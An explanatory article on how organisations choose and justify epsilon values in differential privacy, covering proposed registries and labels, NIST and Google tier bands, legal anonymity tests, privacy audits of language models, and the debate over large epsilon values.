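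Under Howarth's plan, an editorial board would check that an entry is complete but would not judge the deployment. That makes it easier for companies to take part, but the registry would not create the pressure towards smaller values that Dwork and colleagues hoped for. OpenDP wants practitioners to use existing deployments as a baseline, and expects good practice to emerge over time. But the baseline could also encourage larger values. If most organisations chose their values for accuracy, the next one can cite them and do the same, much as the Israeli team took its limit of 10 from what others had done. The field for an organisation's reasons matters most here, because it would let readers tell whether a value was carefully chosen or copied.

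### A label for the public

A registry helps people who look for it. Dibia and colleagues wanted a standard label, like the nutrition table on food, that organisations could attach to a dataset or an app. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations, who had worked on differential privacy for 7.5 years on average. Five had played key roles in US government deployments and six in industry ones. The team recruited them through its own contacts, OpenDP's mailing list and recommendations, so the study records what insiders want. The team did not interview the people whose data the label would describe.

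The information the experts wanted fell into nine groups: the privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, the accuracy of the results, the mechanism, its detailed settings, whether the model is central or local, the results of test attacks, a statement of what the guarantee means, and other background such as the software used. Seven experts thought people often overlook the unit. One hoped a label would force companies to think about it, because some say "user" when they mean "device".

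The experts disagreed about who needs which information. Eight thought the public should see epsilon, and two thought it too technical. Six thought the public should see the unit, and two disagreed. Opinion on accuracy was more divided. Some said that people care whether their data will be useful, while others considered this a matter for analysts. One worried that organisations would use accuracy figures to talk people into giving up privacy. Another worried that people with rare characteristics would not bother to respond if they learned that the noise would hide their group.

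They also disagreed about normal values. Their suggestions for epsilon ran from 0.001 to 20. For delta, one expert proposed 1/√n, where n is the number of people, and another proposed 1/(n × log n). Both rules would allow a procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability δ. With a million people, that procedure would expose a thousand of them on average under the first rule, and would have about a 7% chance of exposing anyone under the second. The first rule is far looser even than 1/n, yet Dibia and colleagues include it in their table of typical ranges.

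Eleven of the 12 interviewees liked the idea of a standard label. Ten favoured two layers, a short summary for everyone and a second page for specialists, although the interviewers had suggested that design. Two wanted a third layer for people in between, such as demographers. Seven would put the label beside the dataset, seven inside the app or service, and three in a registry.

The team's online sample label, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, lists a total epsilon of 2, a delta of 10^(−7) and a user-day unit, with an explanation beside each. It also lists ρ = 3.85, which converts to an epsilon of about 19.6 at that delta, not 2. The label classes any unit covering less than a month as "non-ideal", and that includes its own user-day unit. The numbers are only placeholders, but an organisation could make the same mistakes with real ones, and a reader would need to know the conversion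 formula to notice that epsilon and ρ are inconsistent.

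## Who calls an epsilon strong or weak, and on what grounds?

When an organisation publishes ε = 8, readers still cannot tell from the number whether that is good. Some researchers have tried to settle this by sorting epsilon values into bands such as "strong" and "reasonable". The bands differ between researchers, and most are based more on the values already in use than on how much harm each value allows.

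### From Dwork's examples to NIST's bands

In 2008, Dwork used values of epsilon from 0.01 to ln 3 as examples in an argument about tolerable risk, but she drew no line between strong and weak. Later recommendations were near the top of that range. Joseph Near and David Darais wrote in the last post of a blog series for NIST that researchers had recommended values around 1, but that there was still no consensus on how to set epsilon.

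They still offered three bands. Values below 5 were, by "broad consensus", a conservative choice that gives strong protection. Values from 5 to 20 also gave robust protection "in a variety of settings". Values above 20 might still protect people in some contexts, but nobody had enough experience to be sure.

Their main evidence was the record of systems in use. Many had epsilon values above 1, which academics had objected to, yet none had suffered a successful privacy attack. Attackers had repeatedly broken systems that relied on de-identification.

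That contrast gives some support, but not much, for a band as wide as 5 to 20. Attackers who succeed have little reason to announce it, and a researcher who guesses someone's record from noisy figures usually can't check the guess without the raw data. The evidence also mixes different privacy units. Near and Darais themselves point out that the Apple and Google systems protect one day of a person's data. The definition also allows an attacker to learn a lot within these bands. At ε = 5, a 1% suspicion can rise to 60%, and at ε = 20, a suspicion of one in a million can rise to 99.8%.

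Near and Darais went on to write NIST's guidelines, and their December 2023 draft was stricter. It described a consensus that ε ≤ 1 is conservative and gives strong real-world privacy in most cases. Between 1 and 20, where many deployments fall, it called the situation "less clear", and said experiments had shown that values towards the upper end do not always protect people. A system with ε = 4 therefore moved from "strong" to "less clear", although its guarantee was the same. The draft also warned in a box that large values may not provide meaningful privacy, and it listed how to set epsilon as an open question.

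NIST replaced the draft with the final guidelines in March 2025. Its announcement gives no recommended value for epsilon. It quotes Gary Howarth, the NIST scientist who later led the registry proposal, as saying that differential privacy has "many gray areas" and that organisations must work out the balance between privacy and usefulness each time they apply it.

### Three tiers for machine learning

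The most detailed bands come from the guide to private machine learning by Ponomareva and colleagues, all nine of whom worked at Google. They sort models into three tiers:

- Tier 1, ε ≤ 1, gives "strong formal privacy guarantees". The protection follows directly from the definition, but large models often lose so much accuracy that the tier may be out of reach.
- Tier 2, ε ≤ 10, gives "reasonable privacy guarantees", which they describe as a reasonable level of anonymisation for many applications.
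- Tier 3, ε > 10, gives "weak to no formal privacy guarantees". Any finite epsilon is better than none, but above 10 the guarantee alone is not enough evidence that the data are anonymous. The developer may also need to attack the model as a test, or remove sensitive data before training.

The tiers come with conditions. Developers should choose the lowest tier they can reach. The privacy unit must be a whole user, or a single example if each user contributes at most one. Neighbouring datasets must differ by adding, removing or zeroing out a unit, not by replacing one.

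These conditions can move a model from one tier to another. Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 2 for each message, and some users wrote ten messages each. By the simple rule for groups, those users have a guarantee of ε = 20, which belongs in Tier 3, although the published value falls at the low end of Tier 2. VaultGemma's ε of 2 protects a sequence of tokens, so the tiers do not apply to it directly.

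### Where the limit of 10 comes from

Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 10 a "currently undocumented but still widely used" goal, and they support it largely by surveying that use. For published statistics, they cite ε = 12.2 for demonstration data from the US Census Bureau, 2 for Facebook's mobility maps, and 2 to 16 for Apple's data collection. Of these, only the Census Bureau's guarantee protects a whole person, and its ε is above 10.

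They found much less information about trained models. Microsoft had given its ε = 4 without describing any product in detail. They knew of only one model trained on private data that had launched with a published guarantee, Google's own next-word predictor for people typing Spanish on Gboard. It has ε = 8.9 for all the data on one device. Google then trained about twenty more Gboard models, with zCDP parameters between ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 2. At δ = 10^(−10), the usual conversion gives epsilons of about 4.5 and 15.6 for those limits, so some of the later models may fall outside Tier 2.

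The other ground is accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues collected published experiments to see which values still leave a usable model:

| Model | What the developers did | ε | Relative loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (language) | Fine-tuned a model already trained on public data | 6.7 | About 3% |
| BERT (language) | Trained from scratch | 5.36 | 14% |
| T5 (language) | Trained from scratch | 6.06 | 34%, but none on the final task |
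| ResNet (images) | Protected only the labels of the training images | 8 | 3% |

The BERT experiment protected 128 tokens at a time and the T5 experiment 626. The tiers require protecting a whole user, which is harder at the same epsilon. The experiments therefore show that an epsilon below 10 is practical for a unit much smaller than a user. But Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the datasets were small by industrial standards, and that more data or computing power usually gives a better trade-off.

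They say openly that an epsilon of about 10 is a "sweet" spot because complex models can keep acceptable accuracy there. They also observe that people usually choose values below 1 for ordinary database statistics and relax this to 10 for deep learning. The limit is ten times higher for models because a lower one would make them less accurate, even though a leaked medical history harms a person just as much whether it came from a neural network or a table.

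### What "reasonable" allows

Set against the belief bound, Tier 2 covers very different guarantees. At ε = 1.1, just inside the tier, a 1% suspicion can rise to 2.9%. At ε = 10 it can rise to 99.6%. The bands also contradict one another over much of this range:

| ε | Highest belief from a 1% suspicion | Near and Darais, blog post | Near and Darais, 2023 draft | Ponomareva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
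| 1 | 2.7% | Strong | Strong in most cases | Strong |
| 4 | 36% | Strong | Less clear | Reasonable |
| 8 | 97% | Robust in a variety of settings | Less clear | Reasonable |
| 15 | Over 99.99% | Robust in a variety of settings | Less clear | Weak to none |

Ponomareva and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that a guarantee of about ε = 10 "might seem dubious". They answer that the bound describes a worst case that does not arise in practice. The total epsilon of a DP-SGD run is calculated on the assumption that the attacker sees the model after every update, but developers normally release only the finished model. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2018 that keeping the intermediate versions secret can strengthen the guarantee considerably. Their result holds only under certain conditions, and the benefit is greater for examples used early in training than for those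 used near the end. Ponomareva and colleagues expect better privacy accounting to show that trained models are more private than people now think.

That may well be right, but a developer can't publish an epsilon that no one has calculated yet. The trade-off curve gives a better defence. With Gaussian noise at ε = 10 and δ = 10^(−5), an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 37% of members. If he began by giving each person a 1% chance of being a member, he should be about 27% sure of the people he flags. Rarer outputs could make him surer, but 27% is far below 99.6%.

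This defence depends on the kind of noise, but the tiers are based only on epsilon. Randomised response at ε = 10 hides almost nothing about a yes-or-no answer, yet it would get the same label as a model with that epsilon. If "reasonable" fits the model, that is because of the shape of its whole privacy curve.

Ponomareva and colleagues see general agreement about epsilon values below 1, but none about what value to aim for when training large models. They expect some researchers to object to Tier 3 and, to a lesser extent, to Tier 2, their middle tier. They also quote Alberto Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, who consider very large values to be differential privacy in name only.

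### How the tiers changed in repetition

The tiers began to appear without their conditions almost immediately. *Making ML models differentially private* (Ponomareva and Kurakin, 2023), a summary Google published for a wider audience in May 2023, keeps the advice to choose the lowest possible tier. But it discusses the privacy unit in a separate paragraph and mentions neighbouring datasets only as something to report, so a reader who copies the list of tiers misses both conditions. It also softens the third tier's label from "weak to no formal privacy guarantees" to "weak privacy guarantees".

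In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) trained models to detect pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and studied whether people can still explain the decisions of a model trained with differential privacy. They chose epsilon using "Google's three-tier framework", but their description leaves out the privacy unit, which would matter if a patient had several X-rays in the data. They also write that Google primarily advocates Tier 2. Google's researchers did write that they "advocate for" the goal of ε ≤ 10, but they told readers to choose the lowest tier possible.

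Manna and Sett tested six values: 0.4, 0.7, 1, 4, 7 and 10. They excluded values above 10 as "high vulnerability", so the tier boundary determined which models they studied. They state that they are not proposing guidelines for medicine, and they describe the disagreement over large values fairly. They write that theorists want ε ≤ 1 because theorists assume an attacker who knows nearly all the training data, while industry often uses values above 7. They cite work by Andrew Lowy and colleagues, who consider that assumption impractical and found that values of 7 or more can still defend against existing membership attacks. But a reader who took only the tiers from this paper would think that Google recommends ε ≤ 10 for patient records.

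*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the tiers to synthetic data, with all the conditions restored. It is harsher about Tier 3, calling the guarantee "vacuous" on its own. For Tier 2, the 2023 guide had described test attacks as possible, and the new guide highly encourages them, along with cleaning the data before training.

The limit stayed at 10, still on the grounds that such values are common in academic papers and products. The 2025 guide describes lower values as currently out of reach for synthetic text and images from large models. Its worked example for synthetic text has a target of ε = 10, with 9 allocated to adapting the language model and 1 to selecting the best output. According to an earlier section, values below ten are "considered a reasonable choice" and those below one are strong. By then, papers had been citing the limit for three years,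 although its authors had first described it as undocumented.

### Standards bodies and the law

ISO/IEC 20889, a 2018 international standard on removing identities from data, covers differential privacy. But OpenDP says in its registry notes that neither this standard nor NIST's draft explains how to choose a reasonable privacy budget or points to public benchmarks. The ISO standard defines only pure epsilon but lists Gaussian noise among its methods, so an organisation could not state that method's guarantee in the standard's own terms.

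The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no threshold for epsilon. It does not apply to anonymous data, and whether data is anonymous depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, assessed differential privacy in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*. It considered whether there was still a risk that someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them, and answered "may not" for all three. It warned against adding too little noise but did not say how much is enough.

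Similarly, under the UK Information Commissioner's Office guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, differentially private output can be anonymous if it contains sufficient noise, and each organisation decides how much is sufficient. In the United States, the privacy rule for health data lets an expert certify a dataset if the risk of identifying anyone is "very small", and it doesn't specify an epsilon either.

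Under these rules, no value of epsilon by itself determines whether data is anonymous. The legal tests consider likely attackers and the other circumstances of a release, while epsilon limits what any attacker could do with the release alone. For example, a table published at ε = 10 might pass because nobody could realistically exploit it, while one published at ε = 1 per purchase might fail because a regular customer stands out.

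Google's 2023 guide nonetheless calls Tier 2 a reasonable level of "anonymization", and its 2025 guide says that synthetic data can be "treated as fully anonymous" given suitable protections, including appropriate parameters and test attacks. These are engineers' judgements. A company that relied on them would still have to satisfy the legal test, and citing a tier would not be enough.

### Why one scale is hard to set

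An example in NIST's draft shows that a band of epsilon values means little without its unit of privacy. A coffee shop sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and one customer buys 610 of them. An attacker knows everyone else's purchases and wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

If the shop publishes its total with Laplace noise at ε = 1 for each purchase, a value classed as strong on every published scale, the noise changes the total by about 1 on average. The attacker subtracts the 22 lattes he knows about and learns that the customer bought roughly 610. The guarantee hides whether the customer bought 610 or 611, but not that the customer bought hundreds. Near and Darais conclude that the unit of privacy, here a single purchase, is in many ways more important to real privacy than epsilon.

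Even when a scale fixes the unit, as the three tiers do, other differences remain. The sensitivity of the data matters, since a rise from 1% to 36% is more serious for an HIV diagnosis than for a taste in coffee. The size of the dataset matters too, because the same limit could be lax for a national statistics office and prohibitive for a small clinic. A scale would also need to specify the period it covers, and whether it applies to one release or to everything an organisation publishes about the same people.

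Current practice does not establish a clear boundary between strong and weak values of epsilon. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, compared values used in industry with those in academic research. Industry values had a wider range on average, government bodies and companies followed different policies, and organisations gave contrasting reasons for their choices. Averaging these values would mix decisions about privacy with decisions about accuracy, and many organisations do not disclose enough to separate the two.

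### The case for a scale anyway

Engineers have no official scale for epsilon, so they take values from one another. Howarth and colleagues, who proposed the registry, observe in a December 2025 summary that the few published lists of deployed values are becoming "de facto benchmarks" for people who design new systems. Their main example is Desfontaines's list. Without an agreed scale, engineers end up using an informal one that nobody has argued for.

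The registry, which held over 30 entries by the end of 2025, would give lawyers and regulators more epsilon values to compare a new system with. But if those values were chosen for accuracy, regulators could use them to tell whether a new value is unusual, not whether it is safe.

NIST's draft went further than a registry. Its executive summary argues that a future standard should prescribe parameter settings, or other solutions, for every hazard the draft describes, so that someone could evaluate and certify a system. Certification would require a passing threshold, whereas at present vendors can truthfully advertise differential privacy at ε = 0.5 or at ε = 50, and a customer who doesn't know the mathematics can't tell the two apart.

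Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, objects that people use the difficulty of interpreting epsilon to promote other ways of protecting data, misleading decision-makers into choosing unsafe methods. In her view, the difficulty comes from judging privacy risk in context, which any serious method has to do. Removing names from records avoids the choice of epsilon, but it doesn't make the risk easier to judge. Her argument is a good reason to keep using differential privacy despite disagreement over epsilon. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for an agreed value, since a company that picks ε = 50 can also say that privacy depends on context.

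The best argument against an official limit is that organisations would treat it as a target. The release of Israeli birth data, which had a self-imposed ceiling of 10 and a final ε of 9.98, suggests how this would happen. The three tiers come with an instruction to choose the lowest tier possible, which is meant to prevent this, but Manna and Sett's summary reversed that instruction. A limit could work differently if exceeding it created a duty, as in Tier 3, which already calls for further evidence above 10. An organisation at ε = 12 would then have to show its test attacks, and one at ε = 9.98 would gain very little by stopping just short, provided that the lower tier also required it to explain why it could not go lower.

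## Is a large epsilon better than no formal guarantee?

At ε = 10, differential privacy allows an attacker to go from a 10% suspicion about someone to near certainty, but researchers who attack systems with similar values usually learn far less. Many organisations rely on this gap when they choose a large ε, and critics and defenders of the practice disagree about what the gap proves.

### Measuring privacy loss from below

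A proof sets an upper limit on a system's epsilon. A privacy audit sets a lower one. The auditor attacks the system and works out the smallest epsilon that could have let the attack succeed as often as it did. Under the definition, an attack's true positive rate is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. Solving for epsilon gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

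The auditor has to know which guesses are right, so she usually plants test examples, called canaries, in the training data and holds back similar ones for comparison. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, after further training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a new dataset without any privacy protection. Their attack found 49.6% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 1% of the held-back examples. Any sensible delta is too small to matter here, so the lower limit on epsilon is ln(0.496/0.01), or 3.9.

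Those canaries each ended in a token that the model had never seen before. With the more usual canaries, which end in a random token, the same attack found only 4.2%, and the lower limit on epsilon drops to 1.4. Both limits are far too low, because a model trained without noise has no finite epsilon. An audit can show that a system leaks at least a certain amount, but not that it leaks no more.

Sampling error can also lower the limit. If these rates came from 500 planted and 500 held-back canaries, the 1% is only five false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be 45% and 2.3%, which would lower the limit from 3.9 to about 3.0.

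Audits can also find mistakes. If an audit's lower limit on epsilon is above the proven value, either the proof or the code is wrong.

### What auditors have found

In 2019 Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans ran standard membership attacks on models trained with differential privacy and found that the attacks revealed much less than the guarantees allowed. Later auditors tried to find out how much of that gap came from weak attacks. In 2020 Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea strengthened the attacks by planting "poisoned" examples designed to affect the model as much as possible. In 2021 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of access. The proved epsilon was tight against the most powerful attacker, which had every capability that the standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes, including a view of the model after every update. Nasr and colleagues got tight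 results again in 2023 by auditing individual training steps.

So the privacy analysis of DP-SGD does not overestimate what its assumed attacker could learn. If a model with ε = 8 resists attacks, it must be because real attackers differ from the assumed one.

These audits required training a model hundreds of times to estimate each error rate. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) cuts this to a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, she guesses the result of each flip and may skip any she is unsure about. Under pure ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so too many correct guesses rule out a small epsilon. For example, an auditor who gets about 84 of 100 guesses right can say with 99% confidence that ε is at least 1.

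| Model | What the attacker sees | Proved ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, audited by Steinke and colleagues | Every update | 4 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier, same method | Finished model only | 4 | 1.3 |
| Six language models, audited by Panda and colleagues | Probabilities from the finished model | 4 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

All these limits hold at 95% confidence. The attacker on the language models was weaker, since he saw only the probabilities that the finished model gives to words, much as an ordinary user might. But the audit also helped him, because each canary appeared about 100 times in training. When Panda and colleagues shortened training so that each canary appeared about once, the measured limit fell to 0.

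*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger gap between proved and measured epsilon, based on audits run after training. In one configuration, Pythia-1B had a proved epsilon of 5 and a measured epsilon of 0.086.

We can't take these numbers as the models' real epsilon, because part of the gap comes from the auditing method. Panda and colleagues' auditor makes 100 guesses, and even if all of them are correct, the audit can only show that ε is at least 2.99, at 99% confidence. Showing that ε is at least 4 would take about 250 guesses, all correct, and showing that it is at least 8 would take about 13,700. *UniAud* (2025) describes the same limit. According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), the one-run method falls short even for plain Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes it.

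Hiding the intermediate updates does not always protect people either. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) cites work by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro, who attacked finished models and got much tighter limits when training had started from worst-case parameters. Most developers do not start from such parameters, but many start from a model that someone else trained, and the guarantee for DP-SGD has to cover every starting point.

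### Language models at ε = 8

The most detailed recent tests at a large epsilon come from Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They further trained language models that others had trained on public text, with and without differential privacy, using dialogues, emails, books, computer code and German Wikipedia articles. Then they tried to tell which texts each model had been trained on.

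They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weaker attack compared the model with the public one it started from. The stronger attack used a "shadow" model, which the attacker trains in the same way on another part of the same dataset. These are the averages for Pythia-1B:

| Attack | Private text | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
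|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Unlike the public training text | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Weaker | Similar to it | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Stronger | Unlike the public training text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Stronger | Similar to it | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The stronger attack still works well at ε = 8, which led Marek and colleagues to recommend values below 0.1 for sensitive data. Someone who ran only the weaker attack would conclude that ε = 8 protects almost perfectly.

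The last column is a reason to be careful with that advice. Under pure differential privacy, the highest possible AUC is e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1, and a small delta barely changes it. Scores of 0.61 and 0.64 are too high to come from membership alone if the guarantee holds. Either the training code does not deliver the stated epsilon, or the attack also picks up some other difference between the two groups of texts, perhaps through the shadow model. The same thing probably inflates some of the scores at ε = 8, since one was 0.98 and Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10^(−5) limits any attack to about 0.88. The fall from nearly 1.00 to between 0.73 and 0.78 is still good evidence that training at ε = 8 prevents much of the leakage, but how much remains is uncertain.

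### Why a weak guarantee can survive an attack

The attacker in the definition of differential privacy knows every record but one. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who knows less in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. He has a list of people, knows that a random half of them are in the dataset, and tries to work out whether Mary is in that half. His uncertainty about everyone else works like extra noise.

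Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients besides Mary, each with a 10% chance of having diabetes, and an attacker thinks Mary is equally likely to have it or not. The number of other patients with diabetes typically varies by about 9.5 either way, so it is hard to tell whether Mary adds 1 to the total. Even if the hospital publishes the exact number of patients with diabetes, the attacker can guess her diagnosis correctly only about 52% of the time.

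But suppose the hospital publishes its count every day, and the attacker knows that Mary was the only person admitted between two of the counts. He subtracts the earlier count from the later one, and the other 1,000 patients cancel out. The table gives the accuracy of his guess when the hospital adds Laplace noise to each count.

| ε for each count | He sees one count | He sees both counts |
|---|---|---|
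| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 4 | 52% | 86% |
| 10 | 52% | 99% |
| No noise | 52% | 100% |

ε = 10 protects as well as ε = 1 until the second count comes out, so an audit of only the first day's count would find them equally protective. The protection in the first column comes from what the attacker doesn't know, which the hospital can't control. In the second column it comes from the noise, and ε = 10 adds too little.

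Lowy and colleagues call their measure practical membership privacy, and its parameter is on the same scale as epsilon. They analysed the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and favours the better ones. For some datasets, a mechanism with ε = 7.5 has a practical parameter of only 0.1, so the attacker can guess correctly whether someone is in the data at most 52.5% of the time. Protection was weaker for other datasets. In one simulation, a mechanism with ε = 28.5 had a practical parameter of 2.14, so the attacker can be right up to 89% of the time. Protection was best when the people in the data resembled one another.

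Lowy and colleagues ran only small simulations. For the exponential mechanism they used datasets of six records, because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of records, though they expect larger datasets to protect people better. For Gaussian noise they used 100 records and a delta of 0.01, far above any delta that an organisation should publish. They also say that nobody should use their measure in place of differential privacy. An attacker's uncertainty can shrink as more information comes out, as it did with the hospital's second count, so their measure's parameters do not add up over several releases as epsilons do.

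Their explanation therefore supports large values most strongly for a single release about similar people when little else is public, and least for a series of overlapping releases, such as daily statistics.

### What a failed attack can miss

An audit can also fail because the auditor chose a poor attack. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the model Pythia-160M without privacy protection and attacked it with random canaries. At a false positive rate of 1%, they found 1.2% of the planted canaries, hardly better than chance. When they used never-seen tokens as canaries instead, they found 60.8%. They argue that developers who test only with random canaries will systematically underestimate what their models memorise.

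A fair objection is that no real user's message contains a token the model has never seen. Mitchell and colleagues answered it with canaries that look more like real data. They used a language model to write plausible office emails, with its randomness turned up so that each email would be unusual. They then mixed these emails into the Enron corpus, a public collection of an energy company's emails, and trained a small model on the mixture using DP-SGD with almost no noise.

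The guarantee for that model is μ ≈ 13,000, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 85 million. On the more realistic assumption that training used each email only five times, μ is about 572 and epsilon about 166,000. Both epsilons are too large to provide any meaningful guarantee. Mitchell and colleagues consider leakage worrying at a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, the same rates the coin survey allows. Only the new canaries exceeded that level, so an audit that used only the older types would have passed the model.

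The experiment also produced a result in favour of large values. Mitchell and colleagues compared two models after the same number of updates, one trained with this tiny amount of noise and one trained only with a limit on each example's influence. The noise clearly reduced memorisation, though it was far too small to give a meaningful guarantee. The comparison is not quite fair, because the noisy model had learned less at that point and needed about twice as many updates to catch up. But it suggests that protection against known attacks begins with much less noise than a meaningful guarantee requires.

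An attack's average accuracy can also hide how exposed some people are. Suppose an attacker can identify 100 of 10,000 people with certainty and has to flip a coin for the rest. His overall accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than guessing, but those 100 people have no protection. They are likely to be unusual, such as the only patient with a rare disease. This is why auditors report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and why an audit should include canaries (planted test records) as unusual as the most unusual real record.

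In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024), Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr retested five defences that come with no formal guarantee. The defences' designers had tested them with weak membership attacks and had not measured the leakage of the most vulnerable examples. With better attacks, the leakage turned out to be about ten times larger. None of the five did as well as carefully tuned DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee was vacuous.

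### The case that it is differential privacy in name only

Josep Domingo-Ferrer, David Sánchez and Alberto Blanco-Justicia are the best-known critics of large epsilon values. They made their case in *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2021) and in a 2022 review of differential privacy in machine learning, written with Krishnamurty Muralidhar. They argue that developers who want accurate models choose an epsilon so large that it no longer guarantees any privacy in advance. Adding noise then works much like the older disclosure-avoidance methods that differential privacy was supposed to replace. Developers have to measure the protection by attacking the model, which they seldom do.

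They add that ordinary regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, can provide similar protection. One such technique is switching off random parts of the network during training. Membership attacks work largely because models do better on examples they have seen, so narrowing this difference makes the attacks harder. In their experiments, regularisation gave a better balance of accuracy, protection and computing requirements than differential privacy.

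The claim that a large epsilon guarantees almost nothing is right for some mechanisms and premature for others. At ε = 10, randomised response gives almost no guarantee, while Gaussian noise still gives a weak one. With Gaussian noise at ε = 20 and δ = 10^(−5), the guarantee has nearly gone, because an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find up to about 87% of members.

A large total ε can also include useful guarantees with a smaller ε for parts of a person's data. In an invented example from Desfontaines, a hospital's model has ε = 21 for each patient. A closer analysis might show that it has ε = 7 for each visit and ε = 2 for each diagnosis, and that 75% of the patients came only once. An attacker who thought there was a 10% chance that a patient had a certain diagnosis could then raise that estimate to at most 45%. The Census Bureau did a similar analysis for the 2020 census,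 by person and by demographic attribute.

The evidence on regularisation gives the critics less support. The study by Aerni and colleagues is the most direct test of whether informal defences match DP-SGD with little noise, and the informal defences did worse. Marek and colleagues tested LoRA, a training method that adjusts only about a million added parameters instead of the model's billion, which limits how much it can memorise. Without differential privacy, the stronger attack scored 0.93 against LoRA on text unlike the public training data, and 1.00 on similar text. At ε = 8 the scores were 0.64 and 0.71. Restricting the model helped a little, and adding the noise helped much more. The noise also reduces accuracy, so these results don't settle which method better balances privacy and accuracy, but they do count against the idea that simpler measures protect equally well.

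The critics are still right to demand testing. If a guarantee rules out almost nothing, confidence in the system must come from testing it with attacks, so an organisation that reports ε = 15 without an audit gives people little reason to trust it. In their guide, Ponomareva and colleagues also ask for further evidence when ε is above 10.

### The case that finite beats infinite

Publishing exact figures, suppressing small counts and swapping records by a fixed rule all have no finite epsilon. John Abowd, the former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, sees the first step in modernising such methods as moving "from infinite to bounded privacy loss". Organisations can then work on lowering the bound. Desfontaines agrees. In his experience, organisations that reject a large epsilon usually publish anyway, using ad hoc techniques such as k-anonymity.

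A table is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their identifying details, such as age group and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. An attacker who finds Mary's group cannot tell which row is hers. But two k-anonymous tables may not be k-anonymous together. Suppose two hospitals that Mary has visited each publish a table with k = 4. In the first, her group's diagnoses are diabetes, asthma, cancer and anaemia. In the second, they are diabetes, migraine, arthritis and gout. If both tables list a patient's main chronic illness, the attacker can conclude that Mary has diabetes, the only diagnosis in both groups.

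Desfontaines gives three reasons to prefer differential privacy even with a large epsilon:

- It has held up well against practical attacks on both trained models and published statistics, while researchers keep breaking the ad hoc methods. He adds that researchers have limited data on this and don't fully understand the reason.
- If someone does find an attack, the organisation can lower epsilon until the guarantee takes hold again. Raising k from 20 to 30 will not stop an attacker who subtracts one count from another.
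- The organisation's staff learn to think about cumulative risk and worst cases, which may let them use a smaller epsilon next time.

The hospital's daily counts are a good test of the second reason. With exact counts and a rule that suppresses anything below 20, the attacker learns Mary's diagnosis for certain whenever the counts are large enough to publish, and raising the threshold to 30 doesn't change that. With noise at ε = 10, he guesses correctly 99% of the time, which is no real improvement. But the hospital now has a setting that works, because lowering ε to 1 reduces his accuracy to 62%.

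This helps only with future releases, though. The hospital cannot take back the counts it has already published at ε = 10, and Mary's diagnosis will stay exposed. After a one-off release, such as a dataset or the weights of a model, there may be no later release to protect.

A published guarantee can also improve without any change to the data if someone finds a tighter calculation. When Desfontaines adopted a better formula for converting from zCDP, several of the values in his list got smaller. Such improvements are less likely for simple releases. For a single table of counts, the best possible calculation is already known, so further analysis can't lower a large epsilon.

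A release with a finite epsilon is also not always safer than a different release with an infinite one. An exact count of a country's population has infinite privacy loss but tells an attacker practically nothing about anyone. A survey that uses randomised response at ε = 20 has finite loss but gives a false answer only about once in 485 million times. A finite epsilon is reliably safer when both releases publish the same statistics, because anyone with the exact figures could add the noise himself and learn whatever the noisy figures reveal.

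Organisations rarely choose between publishing the same data with a large epsilon and with no formal guarantee, because older methods usually publish less detail. Suppose a village has one patient with a rare disease. A rule that suppresses counts below 5 leaves the cell blank, while a noisy count at ε = 10, rounded to a whole number, shows a 1 more than 99% of the time. Suppression therefore protects the patient better from a neighbour who simply reads the table. But someone may be able to recover the count by subtracting the other villages from the regional total, and then the noisy version is no worse. Which method protects better depends on what else the organisation publishes and who is likely to look.

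### What the organisation would otherwise do

Desfontaines prefers a large budget to an infinite one. He presents this as an opinion, based on what he has seen organisations do when they reject differential privacy. The evidence supports him if the alternative is the same data with names removed, or with k-anonymity at the same level of detail. For example, the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy partly because of its attack on its own 2010 tables.

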